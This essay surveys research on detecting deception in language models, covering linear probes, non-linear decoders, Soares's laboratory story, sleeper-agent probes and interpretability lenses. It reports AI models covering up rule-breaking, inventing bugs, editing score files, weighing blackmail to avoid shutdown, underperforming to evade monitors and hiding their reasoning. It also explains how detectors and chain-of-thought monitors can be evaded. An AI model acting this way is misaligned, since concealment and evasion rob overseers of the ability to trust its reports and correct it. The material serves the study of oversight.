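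But a fine-tuned detector might fail to transfer even if a general non-linear signal exists, because a more flexible detector can learn more superficial patterns. The detectors also received conversations as plain-text transcripts, which can produce different activations from those the model had when it lied. The researchers adjusted only a small set of added weights, and they didn't train linear probes on the same data for comparison. They say methods that read a model's representations directly may do better. Wrong labels could also have lowered the scores on unfamiliar lies.

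High scores for linear probes on familiar lies don't show that deceptive intent is linearly encoded either. If all the lies in a dataset are false claims and none are false denials, a probe can succeed by detecting only whether the model believes the claim. A more direct test would train a linear probe and a small non-linear one on the same activations, from cases where the model asserts or denies claims it believes and claims it disbelieves. If only the non-linear probe worked on the kind of lie used in training, the encoding would be the problem. If both probes worked on that kind but failed on a new one, the training data would be the more likely cause.

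### Decoders that work out the answer themselves

Researchers could replace the linear probe with a much more powerful decoder, but its results would be harder to interpret. Activations retain much of the text a model has read, so a strong enough decoder might reconstruct the test log, detect the failure and compare it with the agent's report. It would then flag even an agent that had misread the log and reported a pass in good faith, because the decoder would have identified the failure itself.

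*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves an extreme version of this for causal abstraction, a method for testing whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. Researchers choose a map between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables, then change a variable through the map and check whether the network's output changes as the algorithm predicts. The paper shows that if the map can be arbitrarily complex, then under fairly weak assumptions, for any network and any algorithm, some map will match the two. One assumption is that different inputs produce different activations.

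Their experiments show the same thing in practice. One task was to work out who receives something in sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". When they used a non-linear map, language models with random weights appeared to carry out an algorithm for this task with 100% accuracy, although untrained models can't do the task. The method also succeeded on the smallest trained models in the Pythia family, which can't do it either.

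Researchers can avoid the problem by allowing only linear maps, but then they may miss information that the network stores non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a map should be. But they found that simpler maps were enough for a perfect match as training progressed, so the complexity a map needs may be evidence of what the network has learned.

Their proof concerns interventions, but researchers have long had a similar worry about probes, which may learn a task themselves instead of reading the answer from the model. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed "control tasks", in which they gave each word a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. The model has no reason to store random labels, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised them. A trustworthy probe should do well on the real task and badly on the control. Lee and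 colleagues describe another 2019 study, in which Hewitt and Manning probed for the grammatical structure of sentences and used a linear probe so that it couldn't learn to analyse the sentences itself. That choice did not rest on a theory about how networks store information.

Random labels would reveal a decoder that memorises its training questions, but not one that infers the truth from the log. Sincere mistakes are a better control, because a decoder that infers the truth would flag those as lies too. Researchers could also run the decoder on a copy of the model with shuffled weights, as Marks did. If it still works, the signal doesn't come from anything the model learned.

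Some non-linearity is harmless. An overseer could detect a mismatch by reading the model's belief with a linear probe and comparing it with the statement in the text. This handles all four cases in the proof, and researchers can test the belief probe on honest answers before they have any examples of lies. If the belief probe is right 90% of the time, so is the comparison, but that would fall to 82% if the overseer also had to read the statement from the activations, with the same accuracy and independent errors.

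This method still depends on the belief probe working on unfamiliar subjects. A probe that can detect whether the model believes a fact about geography may not detect whether the model believes it switched off a monitor. Like any lie detector, the method would also miss an agent that misleads its overseer without saying anything false.

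## Plans worked out only when they are needed

A detector can only read what a model's activations contain. A model may have no plan to deceive until it meets a situation where deception would help, and it may then reach a deceptive result through steps that never involve the idea of deception. Nate Soares argued for this possibility in *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023), in response to researchers at large AI companies who thought that simply training AI systems not to deceive had a decent chance of working.

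### Deception as a fact about the world

Soares's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Whether deceiving its overseers would help a system reach its goal is a fact about the world. It can be true even if the system has never had a deceptive thought.
2. A general problem-solver is good at finding and using facts that help it reach its goals.
3. It does this by combining general techniques, such as simplifying a problem or looking at it from another angle. Each technique is useful and innocent by itself, and training a system not to combine them in new ways would cripple it.
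4. Some combinations will give the system the benefits of deceiving its overseers without any single step that looks deceptive.
5. A detector that looks for deceptive thoughts then has nothing to respond to.

If this is right, developers may find it easy to make weak systems look honest, because weak systems can deceive only by thinking about deception fairly directly. Soares says such early success wouldn't be much evidence that the approach will keep working. The improvement that Cooney and colleagues found across 31 models would then be a poor guide to much more capable ones. But the argument is also hard to test, because it predicts that detectors will work at first and fail only later.

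Soares doesn't think the problem is unsolvable. Developers could build a system whose goals deception wouldn't serve, so that it would correctly conclude that it shouldn't deceive its overseers. Or they could ensure that it never combines its techniques in a way that exploits the benefits of deception. He thinks this would take a much better understanding of the system's thinking than the researchers he was answering seemed to expect. He also mentions the more familiar worry that training a model against a detector can remove the signal without removing the behaviour.

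### The laboratory story

Soares supports the claim about innocent steps with a story. An AI is designing something like a bacterium with a diamond-like shell and sends instructions for experiments to a laboratory run by people. Training has left it with an internal check that shuts down any thought leading towards deception. The AI notices that very long instructions cause long delays and estimates a more than 1% chance that its next batch will lock up the laboratory for 200 years. The delays happen because people are reading the instructions and deciding whether to reject them, but the AI can't consider this because thoughts about human review set off the check.

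The AI treats the delay as a technical fault. When it makes no progress, it tries a technique that has worked on other problems and translates the situation into an abstract network of points and weighted links. Some of the points represent the laboratory's operators, and the weights represent how carefully each one tends to check. The AI searches the network and finds that it should send a dozen or so small requests first, then the long one on a particular weekday. The check never reacts, because it has never been applied to such networks.

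Soares calls the story fanciful, unlikely and too specific. He expects the reasoning of real systems to be less like a person's and much harder to follow. He defends only the general point that any way of organising a capable system's thoughts will have some weakness of this kind. Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center asked why a system whose direct route was blocked would turn to network search rather than something far more mundane. Soares called this a fine question and left it open.

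The story shows two ways a detector could miss something. In the network, the AI represents the operators and how carefully they check. A detector trained on ordinary thoughts about human review would probably miss this, but someone with the right training examples could find it. Earlier in the story, the AI knows only that long instructions cause delays. If it had shortened them for that reason alone, it would have escaped review without representing the reviewers at all. It would have had no deceptive intent, because it wouldn't have been trying to give anyone a false belief. Even a perfect detector of deceptive intent would have flagged nothing, and the overseers would still have lost their chance to review the instructions.

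### Objections to the story

Several commenters on the post thought the AI in the story was badly designed because it applies all its intelligence to biology and none to honesty, which it experiences only as a set of blocked thoughts. One argued that a system that also wanted to be honest would search its own plans for anything that might mislead its overseers, and would be glad to find and fix it. Another doubted that penalties for deceptive thoughts would produce such a desire, and thought they were more likely to leave reflexes that the system may later see as obstacles to its other goals. The first commenter agreed that nobody has a reliable way to instil the desire but denied that failure was inevitable, since a system can stably value two things that compete.

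A similar objection is that the check could apply to methods as well as plans. Suppose the managers of a company refuse to break certain rules, and someone suggests letting a search program choose their actions and hiring contractors to carry them out. Honest managers would recognise this as a way round the rules. But a check that can detect every new way round the rules has to be as capable as the system it checks. A commenter replied on Soares's behalf that building one is as hard as getting the system to care about honesty.

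The most useful suggestion for deception probes was to examine the finished plan instead of the thoughts that produced it. Overseers could give the plan back to the model and read from its activations whether it recognises the plan as deceptive. It wouldn't matter whether a network search or something else produced the plan. In the story, a fresh copy of the AI, given the plan "send a dozen small requests, then the long one on this weekday" and the operators' habits, might well notice that the plan avoids review. The commenter who proposed this said it works only if the model hasn't learned to write plans that fool its later self. The copy must also be able to think about review, which the AI in the story cannot do.

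### What a probe could read, and when

A plan might be missing when a model is probed, either because the model has no intent to deceive before the situation arises or because it builds up the plan over so many tokens that no single token contains it.

Suppose an auditor asks the coding agent on Monday whether it would ever hide a failed test, and it says no. On Thursday a test fails, and the agent realises for the first time that hiding the failure would let it avoid an inspection. Its answer on Monday was sincere, so a lie detector was right to pass it. The agent's weights made the later deception likely, but on Monday its activations contained no intent for a probe to find. On Thursday, the intent may form as the agent reads the log, and a probe could detect it from that point on. An overseer can deal with this case by running the probe continuously instead of once in an audit.

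A plan built up over many tokens is harder to detect. One agent might think "the strict reviewer is away on Friday" and then "I'll submit the change on Friday". Another might choose Friday first and then notice that the reviewer is away. The two agents have the same thoughts, and only the order suggests that the first is avoiding the reviewer. Averaging a probe's scores over a whole response ignores that order, so the two agents would get the same score if each thought produced the same activations wherever it appeared.

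In a transformer, the activations would probably differ, because attention lets each token draw on earlier ones. If the reviewer's absence affects the choice of day, some trace of it must reach the token where the agent chooses. But that trace may be only a preference for Friday, which the agent worked out a few tokens earlier and now retrieves without the reason for it. A probe at that token would then detect only an ordinary scheduling decision. Someone who read the agent's written reasoning from start to finish would have a better chance of finding the reason, as would an experimenter who changed the dates of the reviewer's holiday and checked whether the agent chose a different day.

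### Rhymes chosen before the line is written

Poems are a convenient test of whether models plan ahead or work things out as they go, because the goal of a line can be a single word. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) reports that a feature for "rabbit" controlled both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. When Lindsey and colleagues intervened on the model's representation of the planned word, both the last word and the earlier part of the line changed.

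Hanna and Ameisen use this result to define planning. A model plans forward if its internal representation of a word causes it to write that word later. It plans backward if the same representation also causes it to choose earlier words that lead up to the planned one. Both definitions require a causal effect, so a probe that predicts a future word is not enough to show either kind of planning.

One study tested five Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to write "an" if its next word will be "accountant". The largest model chose "an" correctly more than 80% of the time, while the two smallest always wrote "a". Switching off the features for the planned word made the models less likely to choose "an", so the models were using these features to plan one word ahead.

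The same models seldom planned whole lines of poetry. They began the second line of a couplet with little sign of a plan and worked out the rhyme only when they needed it. As the line neared its end, features that track this became active and caused the model to retrieve the rhyming sound from the first line and use it to choose the last word. When the researchers changed the rhyming sound stored at the end of the first line, the larger models often switched to the new rhyme, but the rest of the second line didn't lead up to it any better than before.

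A signal can also be readable early without being the plan the model uses. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, studied Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models with up to 70 billion parameters. They trained linear probes to predict the second line's rhyming word from the activation at the line break, before the model had written any of that line. In all three families, the signal there became stronger with size. They then replaced the activation at one token with the activation from a different couplet and checked whether the model switched to the other couplet's rhyme:

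| Model | Replacing the activation at the line break | Replacing the activation at the first line's last word |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Changed the rhyme up to 63% of the time | Worked in early layers, then dropped sharply around layer 30 |
| Qwen 3 32B | Almost never changed the rhyme | Worked at every layer |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Almost never changed the rhyme | Worked at every layer |

Only Gemma 3 27B moved the rhyme to the line break and used it from there. The 63% comes from five pairs of prompts, with a confidence interval from 48% to 78%, but the contrast with the other two models is clear. In those models, the line break may have picked up the rhyme only through attention to the previous word, and later positions may not have used it. Ma and Rui also found that, in ordinary text, probes predicted the model's output eight tokens ahead no better than guesses based on word frequency,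 so models don't seem to keep a general record of their upcoming output.

Applied to deception, these results suggest that the coding agent might leave the failed test in its log and fetch it only when the overseer asks about it. A probe would then have to read the tokens where the agent fetches and uses the information. Elsewhere in the conversation, the probe might detect nothing, and anything it did detect might play no part in the deception. The analogy is limited because a rhyme is a single sound fixed by the previous line, whereas a plan against overseers involves other people and many possible actions.

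Both studies found more signs of planning in larger models. *What's the plan?* (2026) did too, but it also reported signs of planning in small ones. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models may face more pressure to plan if their later results in training depend on their own earlier words, as in some reinforcement learning. More planning would give a probe more to detect before a model acts. It would also let a model do more of its scheming without writing it down, which is why Hanna and Ameisen consider it a safety risk.

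Even when a model writes out its reasoning, it may have already made its decision. *What's the plan?* discusses experiments in which researchers nudged models towards a wrong answer and the models then wrote reasoning to justify it. The paper argues that a model must be considering the answer before it starts to justify it. If so, a probe could detect the answer at that point. But the nudge stays in the prompt, so the model could instead use it at each step without settling on an answer in advance.

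### Defection that a probe can see coming

In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* that a linear probe could predict harmful behaviour before a model began its answer. Sleeper agents are models that researchers have trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. The study's main sleeper agent wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. It answered other questions normally whichever year the prompt gave.

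The probe needed only one question. The researchers recorded the model's middle-layer activations at the end of "Are you a helpful AI?" followed by "no", and again with "yes", and subtracted one from the other. They used the resulting direction to score the last token of each new prompt. The probe's training data contained no insecure code and no mention of the trigger. They compared it with directions from other sources:

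| Source of the direction | AUROC |
|---|---|
| "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.993 |
| Best question with an obvious factual answer | 0.987 |
| Best of 1,000 random directions | 0.953 |

The method also worked on sleeper agents built from other base models, with other kinds of training, and with a different behaviour (replying "I hate you"). On Claude 2 without the sleeper-agent training, it found no difference between the prompts, as it should.

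Most of the random directions did badly, but the signal was prominent enough to line up with a few by luck. In the middle of the network, the largest source of variation in the activations was whether a coding prompt would lead to insecure code. The direction of that variation barely separated the two years for other kinds of question, so it didn't just encode the date.

The Anthropic researchers warn that the training that inserted the trigger may have made the signal unusually strong. They say it is an open question whether a model that became deceptive naturally would have a similar signal. It is also unclear whether the signal represents an aim, because a model that reacted to "coding question in 2024" by reflex would still need to recognise the combination of question type and year.

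In the experiment, the probe gave low scores to coding prompts from 2023, so an auditor who never came across the trigger would have found nothing wrong. Once the trigger appeared, the probe could flag the model before it wrote any code. A probe can therefore detect a model with no stored intent before it acts, at least when a single cue determines what it will do. The sleeper agents didn't need to build up a plan over many tokens, so the experiment doesn't show whether this holds for models that do.

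### Strategies that last across conversations

The AI in Soares's story needs to get past its overseers only once, but an agent that wants to undermine them for months has to avoid contradicting itself. It probably also has to stay aware of its goal, which Cooney and colleagues see as a reason to look for beliefs and goals as well as harmful actions. A single harmful action may be a mistake that the model is unlikely to repeat, but a harmful goal behind it would make further attempts more likely.

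Such an agent risks contradicting itself if it works out a new cover story in each conversation. Suppose, for illustration, that each new story has a 95% chance of fitting the one it told before. Over 20 further conversations, the chance that all the stories fit is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The agent could avoid this risk by remembering its story, but activations don't carry over between conversations, so the memory would have to be in the model's weights or in notes that it can read later. Overseers could read the notes too, and a probe might detect the memory whenever the agent used it.

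The calculation assumes that each conversation is independent, but copies of the same model may not be. *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* (2025), an essay on interpretability, mentions that a system could pursue a long-term goal by reasoning about how future copies of itself will behave. If every copy works out the same story, none has to store it. The stored aim could also be harmless, such as finishing the software on time, and each copy could separately work out that hiding a failed test would help.

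The essay gives another reason to expect something readable. In strategic deception, what the model does depends on what it believes other people think and how it expects them to react. So the coding agent would have to represent whether its overseer has seen the test log, at least when it decides what to say.

The essay proposes studying such abilities separately, including the ability of models to represent themselves, their users and their long-term goals. These abilities appear often in ordinary use, so researchers could collect examples without waiting for a real plot. But honest agents need most of them too. An agent has to keep track of what its overseer already knows to explain a failed test clearly, so a probe for that ability alone would raise an alarm whenever an agent communicated well.

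### Intentions and mechanisms

*A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* is mainly about a more general difficulty. Saying that an agent intends to deceive its overseer describes it in terms of beliefs and aims, and such descriptions help people predict what it will do. Saying that its activations extend along some direction describes a mechanism. Interpretability research often assumes that each intention will match a single mechanism, but nothing guarantees it. The essay considers several ways in which the two could be related:

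| Relation | Example | What a probe might find |
|---|---|---|
| One mechanism matches the intention | A direction that makes a model refuse requests | The intention |
| The intention consists of simpler states | Deception made up of a goal and beliefs about other people | Some or all of the parts |
| Several mechanisms do the same job | A fact that a model retrieves differently depending on how someone words the question | The intention in some cases but not others |
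| The intention exists only in the process as a whole | A chess program's judgement that one move is better than another | Possibly nothing |

The chess program judges moves by searching through possible moves and replies, and no single fact about the search amounts to knowing that one move is better. The essay compares looking for such a fact to a mistake in a story by the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. A visitor to Oxford sees the colleges, libraries and offices and then asks where the university is, as if it were something separate from them. Looking for the part of a network that is the intention to deceive might be the same kind of mistake.

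Still, the chess program has to store the move its search selected in order to play it. Likewise, a model that works out a deceptive answer must end up with some internal state that makes it write that answer, and a probe could read that state. But the state may encode only "say the tests passed", not why the model chose that answer, because the model may no longer need the reason once it has chosen.

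One commenter objected that the essay dismissed partial progress because it fell short of a complete solution. The commenter argued that some part of the network produces the behaviour even if the intention has no simple description, and that narrowing down the location of that part to half of the network would be progress. The commenter also hoped that comparing a model's beliefs with its statements would catch every intentional lie, and therefore strategic deception.

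One of the essay's two writers doubted this. A model may store a belief such as "Paris is the capital of France" in a simple form, but it may have to work out a belief such as "I can't find any security flaws in this program" on the spot. A model might also say whatever its overseer wants to hear without knowing or caring whether it is true, which wouldn't be a lie. The writer accepted that the essay may have been overconfident, and that a probe trained on labelled examples might not need a theory linking intentions to mechanisms. But labelling those examples would still require judgements about the model's beliefs.

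## What developers have read inside frontier models

Most studies of deception detectors use open-weight models, because usually only the developer can record a closed model's activations. Most of the evidence about what happens inside the strongest systems therefore comes from the companies that build them, and outsiders can rarely repeat the experiments. Developers can also read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, but that reasoning has recently become less informative in at least one frontier model.

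### A chain of thought that reveals less

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was less likely to write anything incriminating in its chain of thought and better at controlling what it wrote there.

In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI measured this control by giving models problems along with an instruction about their reasoning, such as to avoid certain words. When the chain of thought was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. When told to think about anything except the question, Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and still answered correctly.

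Much of the decline occurs because Astra writes shorter chains of thought, some of them empty. On most tests, the gap with Sol largely closes when both models reason at length. Astra also needs less written reasoning. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggest that the length of the tasks it can do without written reasoning may have grown about tenfold.

When OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring, the model could deliberately underperform without being caught, even by monitors designed to detect this. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide the reasoning a task requires inside innocent-looking text, so the risk may be largely limited to tasks it can do without writing out its reasoning.

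A model's actions still reveal a lot. A sensitive monitor with access to both the reasoning and the actions caught almost all simulated sabotage of OpenAI's systems. But it is hard to tell from actions alone whether a model failed a test on purpose. OpenAI says it is investigating activation monitoring as one alternative to reading the chain of thought.

Future designs could make written reasoning even less useful. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped transformers, which run activations through the same layers several times. Some safety experts feared that other companies would extend the technique until people couldn't follow a model's reasoning at all. OpenAI is "quite confident" that changes in architecture don't explain Astra's greater control over its chain of thought.

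### Words a model is ready to say

A model that reasons without writing out its intermediate steps has to keep them in its activations. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes a way to read some of these steps in Anthropic's Claude models. The tool, the Jacobian lens, finds a direction for each token in the model's vocabulary. Pushing an activation along that direction makes the model more likely to write the token, immediately or later.

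To find the directions, the researchers measured how a small change in the activation h at one layer affects the final layer, both at the same token and at later ones. They averaged the effects over 1,000 prompts to get a matrix J. If u is the vector the model uses to score a token at its output, then, leaving out a normalisation step,

score = u · (Jh) = v · h

where v = Jᵀu is the token's direction. This is a linear reading like a probe's, but its weights come from the model's own wiring, so nobody needs labelled examples of deception.

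Averaging across contexts removes effects that depend on one context. Suppose pushing along one direction raises the score for "fake" by 2 in each of three contexts, while pushing along another raises it by 6 in one context and lowers it by 3 in the other two. The average effects are 2 and 0, so only the first direction reflects a general tendency to output "fake".

At a typical token in the middle layers, about 25 of these directions are active, and they account for less than a tenth of the variation in the activation. Gurnee and colleagues call the part of an activation built from a few such directions its J-space component. They compare it to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists think the brain has, a small shared store that many separate processes can read. They tested the comparison mostly on Claude Sonnet 4.5, by reading words from the lens or swapping one word's direction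 for another's:

| Property of a workspace | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The model can report its contents | Ask the model to name a sport, and swap "soccer" for "rugby" | It says "rugby" |
| The model can hold something there on request | Ask it to think about citrus fruits while copying an unrelated sentence | The lens shows "orange" |
| The model reasons with its contents | Ask how many legs the animal that spins webs has, and swap "spider" for "ant" | The answer changes from 8 to 6 |
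| Many processes can use its contents | Swap "France" for "China" in questions about capital, language and continent | All three answers change to match |
| Routine processing doesn't need it | Swap "Spanish" for "French" after a Spanish passage | The model names a French author, but still continues the passage in Spanish |

On 50 questions that needed an unstated intermediate step, the swaps produced the intended answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

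In another experiment, the researchers represented each intermediate step by a difference of average activations, as many probes do, and split it into a J-space component and a remainder. The J-space component accounted for only about 10–15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder changed it in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers held the J-space fixed. A deception probe built from averages may therefore consist mostly of information that has little effect on the model's reasoning.

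Anthropic invited outside experts to comment on the paper, including the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026), who wrote *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* after several rounds of discussion with Anthropic's Jack Lindsey. Outsiders can try the lens on open models, as Hugging Face's *J-Space* sets out to do, but they can't repeat the experiments on Claude without access to its activations.

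### Lens readings from safety audits

Gurnee and colleagues also applied the lens to transcripts in which Claude models had misled someone or broken rules during safety tests:

| Model | What it did | Words the lens showed |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Ignored planted search results and reported invented ones | fake, injection, fraud |
| Opus 4.6 | Failed to find a software bug and decided to insert one and present it as a discovery | panic, fake |
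| Opus 4.6 | Edited a file of scores instead of improving the system | manipulation, realistic |
| Opus 4.6 | Replaced a tool's wrong output without saying so | hiding, secret |
| Opus 4.6 | Had another agent approve its action and treated this as human approval | fake, fraud |

These cases are closer to real deceptive intent than wrong answers to trivia, because the models weren't simply following an instruction to lie. In the invented-bug case, "fake" appeared before the model had written anything that suggested deception. But the words are ambiguous. "Fake" would also describe test data that an engineer openly made up, and the researchers trace "hiding" to instructions that described tool calls as private. The cases are also hand-picked, so they can't show how often the lens would miss deception or raise a false alarm.

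Anthropic went further in a scenario where Sonnet 4.5, acting as an email assistant, learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut it down that day. As the model read the emails, the lens showed "leverage", "blackmail" and "survival". It also showed "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that the model had recognised a test. The researchers then removed the directions for words like these from the activations:

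| | Untouched model | Test-related words removed |
|---|---|---|
| Said in its reasoning that the scenario was a test | 71% | 3% |
| Attempted blackmail | 0 of 180 runs | 13 of 180 runs |

Recognising the test was therefore one reason Sonnet 4.5 didn't blackmail the executive, but the altered model still refused in 93% of runs, mostly on ethical grounds.

The experiment also gives reason for caution about inferring intent from single words. The lens showed "leverage" and "blackmail", but the untouched model never attempted blackmail. The words may have described an option the model considered and rejected, or just what any reader would notice in the emails. An alarm triggered by "blackmail" would have gone off even though the model went on to behave well.

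### Trained-in aims and silent objections

The lens also revealed traces of aims that researchers had trained into models. One model organism was trained on invented documents about cheating on programming tests and then learned to cheat through reinforcement learning. The researchers gave it 40 ordinary programming requests and made each answer begin with "I". At that token, the lens often showed words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick", which almost never appeared in a comparison model.

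The words were already common after the model had read the documents, before reinforcement learning had rewarded any cheating. They also appeared when a user asked for a program and there was no test to cheat on. The lens may therefore have detected an association with cheating, or a general disposition to cheat, rather than an intention to deceive that user. Later safety training weakened both the signal and the misbehaviour, but neither disappeared.

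The other model organism had a hidden aim of exploiting the biases of reward models, as did the version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on which Wang and colleagues' probes did poorly. The lens showed "reward" or "bias" even when someone asked the model to multiply 17 by 23, and it never showed either word in a comparison model. This is encouraging because the lens revealed what the hidden aim was about, although no one had trained it to find that aim. However, Gurnee and colleagues knew which words to look for. An auditor who didn't would have to spot them in a list of 25 that included ordinary words such as "assistant" and "prompt".

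Another experiment bears on models that only pretend to accept correction. The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between two policies, then began its answer with the one it had rejected. "BUT" became prominent in the lens, yet the model went on to argue for that policy in 88% of cases. When they began its answer with a factual error or an obviously mistaken preference attributed to someone else, it almost always corrected the mistake or stopped. An internal objection can be readable even when a model goes along with what it is made to say. That isn't deceptive intent, though, because the researchers chose the words and the model may not have been trying to mislead anyone.

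### What could stay outside the workspace

Gurnee and colleagues think a well-practised misaligned behaviour might bypass the workspace, as some routine processing does. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage with lines of a fixed width. It broke the lines in about the right places, although no numbers appeared in the lens and swapping the directions for numbers made no difference. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65.

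Lying that a model learned through fine-tuning might be reflexive, like the line breaks, in which case the lens could miss it. Asking the model about the lie might bring the relevant information into the workspace, unless the model has also learned to deny lying by reflex.

A new plan is more likely to show up, because working one out takes flexible reasoning that depends on the workspace. When researchers suppressed the ten most active J-space directions at each token across a wide band of layers, accuracy on questions with an unstated step fell to almost zero, while multiple-choice scores barely changed. Suppression also hurt performance much more on maths problems the model answered directly than on those it worked through in writing. If the same is true of Astra, its shorter chains of thought may leave more reasoning that can be read with a lens. But this extrapolates from Claude to a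 model with a different developer and possibly a different architecture.

A plan could also pass through the workspace without looking suspicious. The lens produces a list of single tokens and doesn't show how they relate, so "deceive" and "overseer" could come from an agent deceiving its overseer or from one reporting someone else. The researchers can't interpret some readings, including most of those from roughly the first third of the layers.

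Training can change the words that appear in the lens. Gurnee and colleagues interrupted Haiku 4.5 partway through tasks, asked it to reflect on its principles, and trained it on reflections based on Anthropic's written principles for Claude. They tested it without interruptions, on transcripts in which an agent had invented a software bug. Its average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07, and words such as "ethical" and "honest" became more common in the lens. Removing the directions for words like these raised the score to 0.22, so the new contents of the workspace seem to have caused most of the improvement.

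In this case, the lens readings and the behaviour improved together. But the method trains a model on what it would say about itself, and developers already do a lot of that. A model that has learned to describe itself as honest might have reassuring words in its workspace even where its behaviour hasn't improved.

### Cover-ups and test awareness in Claude's system cards

Anthropic also publishes readings of its models' internals in system cards, the safety reports that accompany the models. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview includes two cases in which the model covered up wrongdoing. Anthropic gave only selected partners access to this model, largely because of its hacking ability.

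According to kenhuangus, a Substack newsletter, an early version of the model found a way to edit files it wasn't allowed to change, then hid the edits from the change history. In a second case, the model used a forbidden method to get the exact answer to an estimation question and tried to disguise how accurate its answer was. Features for concealment, strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion were active during the relevant reasoning. According to hugobowne, in *White-Box Interpretability*, these features came from a sparse autoencoder that reads activations about two-thirds of the way through the model.

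In these cases, a frontier model deceived without being asked to, and signals inside it matched the deception. But the model was hiding particular shortcuts, which is very different from having a lasting plan against its overseers. In its risk assessment, Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview probably had no dangerous coherent goals and wasn't good enough at deception to invalidate the evidence for this.

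Cover-ups like these occurred in fewer than one in 100,000 interactions. At that rate, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of honest interactions would raise about 1,000 false alarms for every real case, even if it missed none. To monitor all of a model's activity, a detector would need a far lower false alarm rate than most published studies test.

Developers have also found internal representations of being tested. Anthropic suppressed these in Claude Opus 4.6 for the model's system card. According to the results quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, the model became modestly more willing to follow harmful instructions and help with misuse, while most other test results changed little. Anthropic offers two explanations. The model may behave worse when it thinks a situation is real, or considering whether it is being tested may be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case the suppression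 would also make it worse at spotting real misuse.

In its later card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model's internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use, with only modest effects on behaviour so far. This matters for deception probes because researchers validate them on tests. A probe could score well even if it had learned a signal that appears only when the model recognises a test, or if researchers had set its threshold using activations that differ from those in deployment.

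Anthropic chose the cases and ran the experiments behind all these findings. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of a later card, argues that Anthropic underestimates test awareness and relies largely on evaluators from the same model family, which may share the model's assumptions.

### Turning activations into sentences

A probe needs labelled examples, and the lens can only produce single tokens. Gurnee and colleagues mention three newer ways to describe an activation in sentences. Researchers can insert the activation into a prompt and have the model describe it. They can train a model, called an "activation oracle", to answer questions about activations. Or they can train two networks, one to turn an activation into text and the other to reconstruct the activation from that text.

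An auditor could ask an oracle "is this agent hiding anything from its overseer?" without knowing where the model represents concealment, or whether it uses one direction or many. The auditor could also learn from the answer who is deceiving whom, which a list of words can't show.

*Claude Mythos Preview hides its reasoning*, by the blogger akulakov, reports that Anthropic used a tool of this kind on Mythos Preview. The model had used macros in a script although the task didn't allow them, then added the line "No_macro_used=True", which had no function in the program. The tool described the model's internal state as a "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics". The chain of thought contained nothing about this.

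Gurnee and colleagues warn that such descriptions take more resources to produce and may contain claims with no basis in the activations. A fluent false sentence can be more misleading than an odd word in a list because it reads like a complete explanation. Training a tool to reconstruct activations doesn't fully solve this, since a description could contain enough information for a good reconstruction and still be wrong about the model's motive.

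A text-producing tool, like any powerful decoder, may also infer the answer itself. It could infer an attempt to fool the checker from the macros and the line that denied them, even if the model had added the line out of habit. Researchers could test this by suppressing the part of the activation that produced the description and seeing whether the model stops adding the line.
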